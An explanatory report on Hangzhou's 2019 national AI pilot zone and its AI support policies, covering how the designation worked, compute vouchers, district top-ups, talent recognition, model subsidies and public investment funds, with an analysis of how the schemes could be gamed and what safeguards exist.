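# Hangzhou's 2019 national AI pilot zone and the city's AI support policies

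## The 2019 designation and the plans that followed

Hangzhou is the capital of Zhejiang, a coastal province just south of Shanghai, and the home of the internet company Alibaba. On 17 October 2019, China's Ministry of Science and Technology approved the city as a "national new-generation AI innovation and development pilot zone". In these pilot zones, local governments try out AI and AI policies, and run social experiments on AI's effects. The city, its districts and the province have since issued a series of AI plans and subsidy rules. Companies can get back part of what they spend on research and on renting computing power, and the city also pays toward recruiting people and developing models. There are also public investment funds.

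### Who decides what

The ministry in Beijing writes the rules for pilot zones, chooses the zones and reviews them. The province screens applications before they go to Beijing. It also issues its own AI policies, which its cities turn into local ones. The city provides most of the detail. It writes the action plans, sets the subsidy rates and puts one of its bureaus in charge. Hangzhou's districts and counties can add rent cuts or start-up money, and they pay part of the city's subsidies.

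The policies do not always specify how much the city and its districts each pay. In 杭州市人民政府办公厅's *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024), the AI measures that the city government's general office issued in July 2024, every rate is a maximum, and the city and districts share the cost "under the fiscal system", with no percentages given. An earlier policy for technology companies, from December 2023, is more specific and has the city and district each pay half of the salary subsidy for a senior foreign expert. It appears in the science bureau's handbook, 杭州市科学技术局's *杭州市科技创新政策选编（2024）* (2024).

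Other cities in the province split the cost of subsidies differently. Under 温州市人民政府办公室's *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）* (2025), Wenzhou's districts budget for the subsidies and pay them in full, while the city contributes a set amount each year to its voucher schemes. The province mostly encourages local spending. In a draft of its 2025 economic policies, *关于推动经济高质量发展的若干政策（2025年版）*, it urged localities to issue compute vouchers, which repay part of a firm's bill for rented computing power, and offered "some" provincial money toward them.

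### How a city became a pilot zone

The ministry issued its rules on 29 August 2019. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the full text into English as *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2020). A city had to meet four conditions. It needed universities or institutes that were strong in AI. It needed, in principle, a national-level high-tech or innovation zone, a core AI industry of more than 5 billion yuan (about $700 million at the time) and more than 20 billion yuan in related industries. It needed data platforms, cloud computing centres and good networks. Its government had to have already published an AI plan, set up a special fund for AI and made an office responsible for promoting it.

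So the ministry was choosing among cities that had already done well, and anyone comparing pilot zones with other cities has to allow for that head start.

An applicant drafted a construction plan covering its present conditions, its goals, the work it proposed and how it would support that work. The provincial government reviewed the plan and sent it to the ministry. The ministry submitted it to a panel drawn mainly from two national AI committees, with other experts from universities, institutes and companies. Before announcing its decision, the ministry considered the panel's comments and the programme's overall layout, which was meant to cover eastern, central, western and northeastern China.

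The approval gave Hangzhou four tasks. The city was to demonstrate AI in ordinary settings such as factories, farms and care for the elderly. It was to run policy trials in areas such as data, intellectual property, recruitment, tax and social security. It was to organise long-term social experiments that recorded how AI changed people's behaviour, their incomes and the structure of employment. Finally, it was to provide infrastructure, namely networks, computing and public data that companies could use.

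The ministry supervised the zone lightly. The city had to send it a report each December through the province's science department, and the ministry would evaluate the zone "in due course". The guidelines contain no timetable for that evaluation and no penalty for a zone that does badly. The ministry wanted the zone to produce practices that other cities could copy.

The ministry aimed to set up about 20 zones by 2023. In September 2020 it replaced the guidelines with a revision that kept this target and put more weight on solving major problems in AI research and in bringing AI to market, according to CSET's translation, *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2023). By March 2021, 14 cities and one county had zones, according to Xinhua's *China expands new-generation AI pilot dev zones to Suzhou and Changsha* (2021).

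CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020), a summary of the programme, lists financial support from both central and local government among the benefits of pilot zone status. The guidelines commit the central government to less. The ministry promised support through "policies and resources" without naming a sum, and told local governments to put in more capital themselves. An applicant also needed its own AI fund before it could apply. In May 2020, Vice Minister Li Meng similarly described the programme as "relying on local governments", according to *China promotes local AI pilot zones* (2020).

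The designation did help cities in later selections. In August 2022 the ministry began backing model uses of AI, starting with ten kinds that included smart ports, driverless vehicles and smart courts. It based the scheme mainly in the pilot zones and let them nominate candidates alongside the provincial science departments, according to *科技部首批支持建设十个人工智能示范应用场景* (2022), a report by the state news agency 新华社. But the stated reward for a project that met the standard was publicity. Hangzhou's laboratories may well receive central research grants by other routes, but the designation itself seems to give the city permission and prestige while obliging it to spend local money.

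### The approval, and what Hangzhou already had

Beijing became a pilot zone in February 2019 and Shanghai in May, before the guidelines existed. Hangzhou was in the first batch after that, named on the same day as Hefei, Shenzhen and Tianjin, seven weeks after the ministry signed the guidelines. That is very little time to draft an application and take it through provincial review and an expert panel, so the four cities had probably started earlier.

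The ministry approves pilot zones by letter. Its letter to Beijing (Ministry of Science and Technology, 2019) is a reply to the municipal government's application. *Hangzhou approved as pilot area for artificial intelligence* (2019), a notice on the city's English-language website, summarises the letter to Hangzhou. The ministry asked Hangzhou to lead the digital transformation of Zhejiang and to contribute to the integration of the Yangtze River Delta, the region around Shanghai. It also wanted more basic research, more work on key technologies, and better institutions for AI. The ministry would support the city and review its progress periodically.

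Most of this could have applied to any rich city on the east coast. CSET's table of zones, compiled from the ministry's notices, lists Hefei's specialities as speech technology and robotics, and Tianjin's as computing capacity and data. Hangzhou's entry reads "academic research, application scene, industrial base", which nearly restates the conditions for becoming a pilot zone.

The city met them comfortably. Zhejiang University began academic work on AI in 1978 and set up a separate laboratory four years later, according to *Hangzhou's advantages in elevating AI industry* (2020). Alibaba supplied cloud computing and a research arm, the DAMO Academy. Hangzhou also had City Brain, a data system for managing traffic and other city services, which gave AI companies a large public customer nearby. An "AI Town" for young companies had opened in June 2017, and by February 2019 the province had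 an AI programme covering the next four years, according to *Zhejiang province reveals plan to further develop AI industry* (2019).

*Hangzhou continues efforts to become artificial intelligence hub* reports that the science bureau counted 212 larger AI companies with 115.8 billion yuan of revenue in 2019. That is about 23 times the ministry's threshold for a core industry, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. The 2020 account of the city's advantages puts its AI workforce at 7,000, which would mean more than 16 million yuan of revenue per worker. Either the headcount covers only specialists or the revenue includes a good deal that is not from AI.

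### Two zones that are easy to confuse with it

In February 2021 Hangzhou received a second title when a different ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, named it an application pilot zone, a designation for putting AI to use in industry. Beijing, Guangzhou, Chengdu and the Binhai district of Tianjin were named at the same time, bringing the number of application pilot zones to eight. Xinhua's *China supports establishment of five new national pilot zones for AI application* (2021) lists the ministry's chosen fields for Hangzhou as city management, manufacturing and finance. English-language reports tend to use "pilot zone" for both titles, but readers can tell them apart by the ministry that granted them.

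Deqing, a county north of Hangzhou, has a separate pilot zone. The science ministry made it the first county-level pilot zone on 2 November 2019, two weeks after Hangzhou's designation, for autonomous driving, smart farming and county government. Counties could apply on looser terms than cities, with no minimum size of industry. Deqing needed those terms, because its own development plan set a goal of 5 billion yuan of core AI output by 2022, and a city had to exceed that figure before it could apply. The plan is reprinted in a collection of pilot-zone documents on 安徽产业网, an industry website in neighbouring Anhui province.

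### The action plan and the policy behind it

Hangzhou presented its action plan at a conference on 28 November 2019, six weeks after the approval. The general offices of the city's Communist Party committee and government issued the plan jointly, which shows that it had backing beyond a single bureau. Its stated aim was for Hangzhou to lead Chinese cities in overall AI strength and AI industry development by 2023.

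The plan has eight groups of measures. *Hangzhou releases guidelines on boosting AI development* lists basic theory, the training of skilled people, technological research and the growth of the industry among them. To advance research, the city promised to support Zhejiang University, Westlake University and Zhejiang Lab in building centres for brain science and AI. It chose medicine, education, finance, transport, commerce, environmental protection, farming and the courts as areas for applying AI. Pan Honghua, deputy director of the science bureau, linked the work to the Asian Games that Hangzhou was due to host in 2022.

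A companion policy in 13 articles set out the subsidies for the plan. It ran from 13 January 2020 to the end of 2023, and the science bureau was in charge. 安徽产业网 reprints it in the same collection. The city would refund 20% of the spending on an ordinary research project, up to 5 million yuan. The ceiling rose to 20 million yuan for chips, core algorithms and operating systems that the city's expert committee recommended. A company or institute building a shared research platform could recover half the price of new equipment, up to 30 million yuan.

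Under a separate formula, the city would cover at most 20% of the total investment in projects that put AI to use, with a cap of 3 million yuan for projects of up to 15 million and 10 million yuan for larger ones. A hospital system costing 15 million yuan could receive up to 3 million, and one costing 40 million could receive up to 8 million. For projects above 50 million, the cap kept the city's share below 20%.

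Press coverage conflated some of these figures. Sarah Dai reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the city would pay up to 30 million yuan per project for open platforms, hardware, algorithms and operating systems (*Hangzhou dangles up to 30 million yuan in AI subsidies*). Under the policy itself, only shared research platforms can receive up to 30 million yuan, while open innovation platforms can receive at most 5 million.

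The articles that offer no funding are closer to what the ministry meant by policy trials. The city promised to buy qualifying AI products first, release public data to AI companies and take a "prudent and tolerant" attitude to new kinds of AI business. It also promised to set up a leading group to coordinate the zone and a statistical system to measure the AI industry.

Social experiments received less attention. The ministry had asked for long-term records of AI's effects on jobs and incomes, but Hangzhou's policy has only one sentence on the subject, about new methods of government. Hefei, approved on the same day, gave the experiments their own heading in its plan and named factories, schools and elderly care as settings for them. Hangzhou treated the pilot zone mainly as an industrial programme from the start.

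### The No. 1 project

That emphasis suited Zhejiang's leaders, who at the end of 2017 had made the digital economy their first economic priority and called it the No. 1 project (一号工程). This priority included AI. The province's digital-economy research programme has an AI strand, and Hangzhou's 2020 policy offers support to companies that win a place in it.

In February 2019 Hangzhou's general office divided the year's government work report into tasks and assigned each one to departments and districts (杭州市人民政府办公厅, *2019年政府工作报告重点工作责任分解*, 2019). The first office named for a task had to lead it and report on progress, problems and next steps by the tenth of the month after each quarter. The city's inspection office followed up. The list covered all of the government's work, not only digital projects, but it gives a fair idea of what a provincial priority meant for a bureau chief.

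By 2023 the project had a new name, the "No. 1 development project" for innovation and higher quality in the digital economy. The name appears in a city draft for 2023 to 2025, *杭州市视觉智能（数字安防）集群培育提升三年行动方案（2023-2025年）*. The draft applies the project to security cameras and related equipment, an established Hangzhou industry that the city wanted to move up into machine vision.

### The later documents

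In December 2020 the city issued general opinions on science policy (document No. 128), in force from 17 January 2021. In them, Hangzhou commits to speeding up the pilot zone and creating an AI sub-fund within its angel investment fund. The city had already promised an AI angel fund in its January 2020 policy, so either that fund had been delayed or the city had moved it into the angel investment fund.

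Document No. 55 of 2023, on speeding up innovation in the AI industry, was one of a batch of industry policies. The science bureau's list also includes policies for green energy, new materials, high-end equipment and synthetic biology. The provincial government's general office followed the same year with its own guidance, No. 65, which set goals for 2027 (浙江省人民政府办公厅, 2023).

The 2020 policy lapsed at the end of 2023, the action plan's deadline for making Hangzhou a national leader. The measures of July 2024, No. 40, took effect on 19 August that year and run to the end of 2027. They enlarge the compute vouchers and add rewards for registered and open-source models. The economy and information technology bureau now leads, replacing the science bureau, which led in 2020. The measures do not mention the pilot zone.

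Zhejiang's 27 measures to support AI innovation (No. 10 of 2025), which cover six areas, took effect on 31 May 2025, according to *Anchoring Trillion-Dollar Industry Zhejiang Builds Artificial Intelligence Development Hub* (2025). Four days later, Hangzhou released its own plan for the year, with 17 initiatives and 20 supporting policies. The city's April draft for comment, *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025年版）* (2025), had asterisks in place of the targets for computing power and industry revenue. China Daily's *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025) reported that the June version set these targets at 50 EFLOPS (an EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second) and 390 billion yuan, both due by the end of 2025.

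## How the city pays part of firms' computing bills

Most AI start-ups train and run their models on specialised chips rented from a cloud company or data centre, and for some of them the rent is the largest cost. Hangzhou repays part of this rent through compute vouchers (算力券). The city set aside 50 million yuan for the vouchers in 2023, to help small and medium-sized firms, and raised the amount to 250 million yuan a year from 2024, according to 祝 and 郑 in *涌金楼丨这笔token账，杭州出手了* (2026).

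### From contract to payment

A firm first chooses an eligible supplier. In the July 2024 measures, the General Office of the Hangzhou Municipal People's Government limited the additional vouchers to computing from AI data centres that fit the city's plan for where to build them, or from partners in a scheme that matches firms needing computing with firms selling it. The firm then signs a contract, and the economy and information technology bureau, which runs the vouchers, pays a percentage of the fee.

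The percentage depends on the equipment and the work. Firms can get up to 30% if they train or run models on Chinese-made equipment, or if they build AI agents or model services on a filed foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model that its developer has registered with China's internet regulator. Other firms can get up to 20%. Each firm can claim up to 8 million yuan a year, but the city "may relax" this limit for companies developing large models that handle images or sound as well as text. The measures give no figure for the relaxed limit.

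The measures also don't describe the paperwork for claims. The same bureau's voucher for factories buying digital systems gives some idea of how it handles them. *@杭州企业 制造业“专用补贴券”来了* (汪 and 马, 2026) explains that manufacturers apply online and get back 20% of what they have paid under the contract, up to 200,000 yuan. They cannot use the same invoice to claim a similar city subsidy, and the bureau stops paying when the money runs out. Claims for compute vouchers probably work similarly, so a firm would have to pay its supplier first.

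If any subsidy in the 2024 measures overlaps with another Hangzhou policy of the same kind, a firm gets only the better one. Read strictly, this rule might stop districts from adding their own money to a city subsidy, but officials in Shangcheng, a central district, evidently did not read it that way.

### What a contract earns

A firm that rents 10 million yuan of computing on Chinese-made equipment gets 3 million back at the full 30% rate. The subsidy is capped at 8 million yuan, which a firm reaches with a contract of about 26.7 million yuan at the 30% rate or 40 million at the 20% rate. The firm pays the full price of any computing above that amount. About 31 firms claiming the maximum would use up the city's annual budget for the subsidy.

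Shangcheng's 2025 draft, *上城区打造人工智能先导区若干政策措施*, would match the city's payment in full, up to 5 million yuan per firm a year. For contracts on Chinese-made equipment, the two payments would add up as follows, in millions of yuan:

| Contract | City voucher | Shangcheng match | Share of contract covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 60% |
| 20 | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| 30 | 8 | 5 | 43% |
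| 50 | 8 | 5 | 26% |

The match reaches its limit first, at a contract of about 16.7 million yuan, so the top-up covers the largest share of the bill for small and medium-sized customers. A company training a very large model would soon exceed both limits unless the city relaxed its own limit.

Shangcheng proposed the match in a draft issued for public comment, and it is unclear whether the final rules kept it, so a firm there cannot count on 60%. The district would also pay more than the match itself, because districts already fund part of the city's voucher.

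### The preference for Chinese-made equipment

The ten-percentage-point gap between the voucher rates can change which equipment is cheaper for a firm. After the voucher, a firm pays 70% of the price of Chinese-made computing and 80% of the price of anything else. Chinese-made equipment can therefore be priced up to about 14% higher for the same work without costing the firm more. With Shangcheng's match, the firm would pay 40% and 60%, and the Chinese option could be priced up to 50% higher. These figures hold only for contracts below the caps.

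The city's April 2025 draft plan, *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025年版）*, would also have widened the gap between support for Chinese-made computing and support for other computing. It describes a national "smart voucher" (智能券) that pays 30% on Chinese-made computing and 10% on other computing. A firm that also qualified for the city's voucher could raise its total support to 45% or 25%, which is 4.5 million or 2.5 million yuan on a 10 million yuan contract. Shanghai also promises to recommend local firms for the national voucher in its July 2025 measures, *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施*.

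Under the same draft, chip designers and model companies in Hangzhou would work together on a new generation of domestic processors. The higher voucher rate therefore looks like a way to find customers for an industry the city wants to build, as well as to cut start-ups' costs. But a firm building on a filed foundation model can apparently get 30% whatever equipment it rents, so the voucher gives it no reason to prefer Chinese chips. This exception is large because many young companies build on someone else's model instead of training one. The 2024 measures also do not define "Chinese-made", so the bureau must decide whether, for example, a server assembled in China around foreign processors qualifies.

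### The billion yuan announced in 2025

In June 2025 the city announced compute vouchers worth 1 billion yuan over four years, according to *Hangzhou rolls out 20 new policies to build artificial intelligence hub*, a notice on a local news site. This is almost certainly the existing budget of 250 million yuan a year, stated as a four-year total. The 2024 measures apply in four budget years, 2024 to 2027, and the April 2025 draft kept both the annual sum and the end date. If the four years began in 2025 instead, the announcement extended the scheme by a year without raising the annual amount.

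*Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub*, on the city's English-language website, put the programme at 10 billion yuan, which would be 2.5 billion a year. This is probably a translation error, because 1 billion is written in Chinese as "10" followed by the character for 100 million.

Both reports also mention combined subsidies of up to 60%, without saying who pays each share. The 60% probably consists of the city's 30% and an equal match from a district, since the city and national vouchers together reached only 45% in the April draft.

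### What the districts have paid

The 250 million yuan is the city's annual spending limit. The best figures for what firms have received come from the districts and are much smaller.

West Lake district introduced its own compute vouchers in March 2025, along with model vouchers (模型券), which repay part of what a firm spends on using another company's AI model. By the autumn of 2026, the district had paid small and medium-sized firms 16.6 million yuan in computing subsidies since 2024, according to *“算力券”“模型券”精准滴灌 西湖区人工智能产业规模领跑全市* (项, 胡 and 郑, 2026). The money went out in 75 grants averaging about 220,000 yuan, and some firms may have received more than one. The largest grant that the article names went to Mitatan (米塔碳), a company that makes AI weather forecasts for power suppliers and emergency services. It received 1.47 million yuan in 2025, nearly 9% of the total.

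The district paid more than that, 26.85 million yuan, in compute vouchers for open-source communities, which let developers share models and try them out. West Lake is home to two of them, ModelScope and Datawhale. 项 and colleagues do not say how much each received or how many developers used the computing. Compute vouchers are not the district's main form of support; in 2026 alone it had handed out more than 300 million yuan in AI subsidies of all kinds.

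Binjiang district has gone furthest in removing the paperwork. In March 2026 it published ten measures for one-person AI companies and, with Alibaba Cloud, set up a scheme that subsidises 60% of their computing. Firms on the district's list receive the subsidy as credit in their Alibaba Cloud accounts without having to apply (孟, 肖 and 涂, 2026, *算力补贴“无感”到账，AI创业“轻装”上阵 高新区（滨江）为“AI+OPC”算好“减负账”*). One recipient, Shenru Yunjing, sells software that drafts bids for contracts. It spends tens of thousands of yuan a month on computing, between 30% and 50% of its costs, and its first credit, in October, was a little over 20,000 yuan. Another, the video company Qiwan Zhichuang, has a core team of eight, and computing makes up nearly 90% of its operating costs.

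Credit is worth less than cash. A firm that spends 100,000 yuan and then receives 60,000 yuan in credit gets 160,000 yuan of computing for 100,000 in cash, a discount of 37.5%. The discount would approach 60% only if spending the credit earned more credit, and the firm would still have to spend the money at Alibaba Cloud.

### Token cards and cheaper subscriptions

Many small teams pay for AI tools by subscription or by the token, the small unit of text or other data that suppliers use to measure a model's use, and never rent chips. On 3 September 2026 the city's talent service centre announced a pilot offering them free cards, which 陈 (2026) reports in detail in *杭州又出手了！年轻创业者用AI也有“补贴”了*. People working in Hangzhou's 35 city-level student start-up parks could collect one card each from 20 September, first come, first served. Each card holds 10,000 credits, worth about 500 yuan, for Qianwen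 Office, an Alibaba tool that writes reports, makes slides and analyses data. Applicants had to bring a staff badge or other proof that they worked in the park, according to 张 (2026) in *免费发放Token卡 这笔“AI水电费”杭州为你买单*.

The centre estimates that a team of ten commonly spends several thousand yuan a month on tokens. Ten cards, worth 5,000 yuan in total, might therefore cover one month, provided the team can do its work in Qianwen Office. 张 interviewed a maker of AI short dramas who pays at least 10,000 yuan a month in subscriptions and relies heavily on OpenAI's models, which the card does not cover. The card is more useful to a firm like the robotics start-up in 陈 (2026), *杭州给创业者发Token卡！创业服务又多了一项“算力支持”*, whose founder planned to try moving its quotation software from the company's own server to Qianwen Office. If that works, the firm will save on maintenance and Alibaba will gain a regular customer.

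Shangcheng chose a different supplier, the Chinese model developer Zhipu, and began offering discounts on its AI coding subscriptions on 10 September 2026. According to *从算力券到全民token普惠 上城为万名开发者降低AI使用门槛* (刘, 朱 and colleagues, 2026), anyone working or studying in Hangzhou gets 44% off a quarterly plan or 51% off an annual one, which cuts the price of the basic annual plan from 1,416 yuan to about 694. Companies registered in Shangcheng get 55% off annual team plans, up to 1 million yuan per firm. The district and Zhipu share the cost, but the article does not give the split. The head of a two-person company that had been spending nearly 4,000 yuan a month on AI tools told the reporters that it would now use Chinese models more often.

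### What can go wrong

Because the subsidy is a share of the contract price, companies can collect more by inflating that price. If a supplier and its customer write 20 million yuan on a contract for 10 million yuan of computing, the voucher rises from 3 million to 6 million yuan, and they can split the extra 3 million. Two companies with the same owner can gain without inflating the price, because the customer's payment stays within the group and the group also receives the voucher.

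The accounts of payments in Hangzhou mention no such case, but they are weak evidence because they rely largely on officials and grateful recipients, and district media outlets helped write some of them. The city's safeguards include restricting the choice of suppliers and capping most claims, and the April 2025 draft would have limited payment to amounts "actually incurred" under the contract. But the published 2024 measures do not require the supplier and customer to be unrelated. Beijing's 2026 guide for applicants, *算力券政策申报说明*, does require this, and rules out any shared shareholding, directors or senior managers. Hangzhou has more reason than most cities to copy this rule, because Alibaba both sells computing and develops large models, and the city may lift the cap for large-model developers. Hangzhou's application rules may already include such a requirement.

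Another risk is that the subsidies support idle data centres. The city subsidises interest on loans for building data centres and then, through the vouchers, pays firms to rent from centres in its plan. Vouchers can therefore keep a centre in business for a while even if it is in the wrong place or has the wrong chips. None of the payment reports identifies an idle centre in Hangzhou. A simple safeguard would be to pay only for computing that the customer has used, as a Beijing development zone does under its *经开区2025年下半年“算力券”办事指南*. Hangzhou's 2024 measures refer only to the contract fee, so on their wording a firm could claim for capacity it left switched on and unused.

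Suppliers can also keep part of the subsidy by charging more. If a cloud company raises the price of a 10 million yuan contract to 11 million, the 30% voucher grows to 3.3 million and the customer pays 7.7 million. The customer saves 2.3 million compared with paying the old price without a voucher, and the supplier gets the other 1 million. Nobody has shown that this happened in Hangzhou, but the reports do document that the newer schemes depend closely on single suppliers. Binjiang's scheme and the token cards depend on Alibaba, and Shangcheng's scheme depends on Zhipu. Competition normally limits price rises, but a firm that can spend its subsidy in only one place has less reason to take a competitor's offer. Firms in Binjiang have asked for a wider choice of models, and 孟 and colleagues report that the district plans to add some. Shangcheng at least got Zhipu to bear part of the discount.

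Officials have done more about slow repayment than about any other problem. A start-up with a 10 million yuan contract may have to pay the full amount before it receives any of its 3 million yuan back, and firms that can easily do so need the voucher least. Binjiang designed its automatic credits for companies that were short of computing and dreaded forms. This is fair evidence that applications were a burden, but it doesn't show how long firms had waited. The city's April 2025 draft proposed a platform where firms could find computing, pay their bills and redeem vouchers quickly. Even in Binjiang, the help comes after the first bill. Shenru Yunjing moved to the district at the start of 2026 and received its first credit in October.

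## Support for talent, models and companies

Hangzhou set aside 4.79 billion yuan in its 2024 budget to recruit and train talent, according to economic policies reprinted in the science bureau's handbook. That is about 19 times the yearly budget for compute vouchers. The budget gives no separate figure for AI, and the city also counts prize-winning architects, doctors of traditional medicine and masters of arts and crafts as talent. Districts also budget for talent. Binjiang set aside 1.82 billion yuan for science, technology companies and talent in its 2025 economic policies, *关于推动经济高质量发展的若干政策（2025年版）*, again for all fields.

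### Teams and individual experts

The city's 2019 guidelines offered up to 10 million yuan to research teams that the province or the city had recognised as a "leading innovation and entrepreneurship team". The December 2023 rules for technology companies offer up to 5 million yuan, only to teams at companies that the city has newly selected. The lower limit is not necessarily a cut, because the 2019 guidelines also covered provincial teams and did not require teams to be at a company. The higher limit may have been meant for provincial teams.

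A company that hires a senior foreign expert can get up to 600,000 yuan a year toward the expert's salary. For hiring an "overseas engineer", a lower category, it gets 100,000 yuan from the city and district, plus a provincial contribution.

A draft of the city's rules for 2023 to 2025, *杭向未来·大学生创新创业三年行动计划（2023—2025年）实施细则*, offers Chinese citizens returning from abroad 30,000 to 1 million yuan for a project, or up to 5 million for exceptional projects that pass a fuller review. Applicants normally need a foreign master's degree, though a bachelor's is enough for a start-up. People with Chinese degrees can also qualify after at least a year of work or study abroad. A registered legal entity must run every project.

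The July 2024 measures gave AI its own track in the West Lake Pearl programme (西湖明珠工程), through which the city selects leading people and teams. AI applicants therefore compete with each other instead of with biologists or engineers from other industries. The measures do not specify an amount of funding for the track. The April 2025 draft would have given it extra places.

Winners of AI competitions in Hangzhou can also apply for the matching class of talent status. The city's main start-up contest drew 2,371 entries in 2026, and 13 of the 16 finalists said they were interested in settling in Hangzhou, according to 杭州网's *智汇杭州揽英才 2026杭州国际人才大会集聚全球AI创新力量* (2026). The organisers say 409 projects have settled there over 12 years, or about 34 a year, but do not say how many are still operating.

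Hangzhou's newest scheme expands its joint fund with the National Natural Science Foundation of China from 70 million to 300 million yuan a year, according to 每日经济新闻's *1.5亿支持青年，杭州“换个姿势”继续抢人* (2026). Half the money is for young AI researchers, whom the city hopes to attract from abroad. In funds of this kind, the local government proposes the research questions and scientists anywhere in China can apply, but the foundation runs the peer review, so reviewers outside the city choose which projects to fund. Local governments usually contribute three yuan for every one from the foundation. At that ratio, Hangzhou would pay about 225 million yuan a year, nearly as much as it budgets for vouchers. The detailed rules are due in 2027.

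### Who counts as talent

Most of these benefits depend on official recognition, and the city's criteria suit people with long careers. The *杭州市高层次人才分类目录（2019年修订版）* (2019), its catalogue of high-level talent, has five classes from A to E. Class A includes Nobel and Turing laureates and members of the national academies. Class B includes winners of national awards and holders of state research titles. According to a version of the catalogue for applicants, different offices check different honours. The science bureau handles academy members, and the construction commission handles winners of the Pritzker architecture prize.

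A 26-year-old engineer who has trained a large model may have none of the qualifications on the list, so Hangzhou lets chosen companies certify their own staff. The December 2023 rules opened this to qualifying technology companies, and the July 2024 measures added a special authorisation for promising AI firms. The city's talent office and its economy and information technology bureau pick the firms. The April 2025 draft describes the arrangement as "the firm certifies, the government honours" and suggests judging people by their pay, how often others cite their code, their standing in open-source communities, and their experience of training models on thousands of chips at once.

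The benefits vary by class and by district. West Lake district uses similar evidence to admit open-source developers to its own class F, below the city's five classes. A developer in class F gets 2,500 yuan a month toward rent for five years, a total of 150,000 yuan, according to the district outlet 美丽西湖's *如何识别AI开源人才？OPC九级能力标准（试行）正式发布* (2026). If a company could certify 20 employees for a benefit of that size, they would receive 3 million yuan of public money. The 2024 measures include no quota or audit to keep a company from certifying employees too generously. Pay is probably the best safeguard among the proposed criteria, since a company that inflates a salary has to pay it.

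West Lake officials have been fairly open about the weakness of the old system. The head of the district's talent centre said it wanted to notice good open-source developers who do not come across well in a CV. In June 2026 a local university, the district and several partners published a nine-level standard for people who run one-person AI businesses. The district plans to work it into its talent rules. Level six requires a paying customer, which is hard to fake. Level eight relies mainly on how many tokens a person's AI agents use in a year, from 100 million to 100 billion. This is a poor test because a developer with wasteful agents would outrank one who did the same work with a tenth of the tokens.

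### Models

A company that files its own generative model with the national internet regulator can claim a single payment of up to 500,000 yuan from Hangzhou, based on what it spent on testing the model and related costs. The city's internet office and economy bureau are in charge of the payment, which in effect subsidizes compliance with national AI rules. West Lake alone had nine filed models by the autumn of 2026, according to 项 and colleagues, so the city could have paid at most 4.5 million yuan for them under this rule.

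Models that have passed filing can also qualify for larger sums. In November 2025, nine city bodies issued measures for platform companies, *杭州市支持平台经济高质量发展若干举措* (2025), which offer up to 50 million yuan for a general-purpose model that handles several kinds of data, up to 5 million for a specialised model and up to 500,000 for other models that a firm has developed itself.

The city had announced the 50 million yuan ceiling in June 2025. Its English-language website described it as support for "core tech and model development", but the April draft offered that maximum only for foundation models. To qualify, a model had to be filed, use the developer's own core technology and reach an internationally leading level in tests by an outside body. The lead developer would then recover an unspecified part of its training costs. The city would also choose up to ten industry models a year and pay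 up to 5 million yuan for each.

A separate article covered core technology, with much lower limits. The city would pay 20% of the cost of an ordinary competitive research project, up to 3 million yuan, and up to 10 million yuan for a major project it designed itself or put out to an open call. A company that wins a national or provincial research grant can get another 25% of the grant from the city, up to 5 million yuan.

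A company must show world-class results to receive the foundation model subsidy, so it has to pay for training first with money from elsewhere. The subsidy may encourage investors to back a training run, but a start-up cannot use it to rent its first chips.

The 2024 measures also include a smaller scheme for open-source developers. The economy bureau selects up to ten companies based on downloads, performance rankings and contributions to the community, and gives each between 200,000 and 1 million yuan. Together they can receive at most 10 million yuan, a fifth of the ceiling for one foundation model. The April draft would have let individuals compete too.

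### Chips, factories and data centres

The 2024 measures cover what the city calls the whole industry chain, from chips and servers through data and models to applications. For chips, they mostly state ambitions, and the detailed subsidies come from districts. Binjiang's 2024 policy, *关于进一步推动集成电路和算力产业高质量发展的若干政策*, pays up to 30% of the cost of a chip's first manufacturing run if the run costs less than 10 million yuan, and up to 15% if it costs more. At the full rates, a company that spends 9 million yuan gets 2.7 million back and one that spends 11 million gets 1.65 million, so a company just over the 10 million threshold has a good reason to make its first run smaller.

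Binjiang also rewards dataset owners with 10% of the income from each use, up to 1 million yuan a year, once more than three unrelated companies in the district have used the data. Device makers that try a new local chip can recover up to 30% of the purchase price if they have no ownership ties to the chip company.

The city rewards up to five AI solutions a year that manufacturers are using for the first time, with a ceiling of 5 million yuan. The economy bureau chooses the solutions. As with the vouchers, the published conditions do not require the provider and the manufacturer to be unrelated. The April draft would have replaced the reward with a subsidy of at most 30% of a project's investment, or up to 3 million yuan for a 10 million yuan project.

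Hangzhou funds innovation centres in new industries for three years, covering up to half of each centre's approved spending, to a maximum of 5 million yuan a year. To qualify, a centre needs the city's recognition, a research team with a clear leader and at least 10 million yuan of investment.

The city subsidises loan interest for companies that build data centres. It pays up to 1.5 percentage points of interest, capped at half of the interest due and at 10 million yuan per company per year. To qualify, a project must be part of the government's plan for computing facilities and cost at least 50 million yuan, and the loan must come from a partner bank at a reduced rate.

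A loan of 100 million yuan at 3% carries 3 million yuan in interest a year. The borrower can get at most 1.5 million, because the first two limits both come to that amount. At 2.5%, the limit of half the interest applies and the maximum falls to 1.25 million. At 4%, the maximum is still 1.5 million, although the borrower pays an extra million in interest. The annual cap affects only loans of about 667 million yuan or more.

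### The public investment funds

Companies that need more than a grant can seek investment from the "3+N" funds, a group of public funds built around three parent funds. The funds buy stakes in companies to make a profit, so their managers assess each business, and meeting a list of conditions does not guarantee investment. The 2024 measures direct the funds toward early investment in start-ups founded by AI specialists.

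In June 2025 the city set a target of 100 billion yuan for AI. The April draft defines this as the combined size of all the funds in Hangzhou that invest in AI, including private money and bank capital, although the English announcements call it a single "artificial intelligence industry fund". The city itself contributes much less. Its 2024 budget gave a total of 5 billion yuan to government industry funds and the reform of state-owned companies, across all industries.

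The April draft also proposed a direct investment fund for local AI start-ups and protection from blame for managers whose investments fail. The protection may matter more. Public funds tend to prefer safer, older firms because officials can face an inquiry for losing state money on a young company but usually face no consequences for turning down one that later succeeds.

### When subsidies overlap

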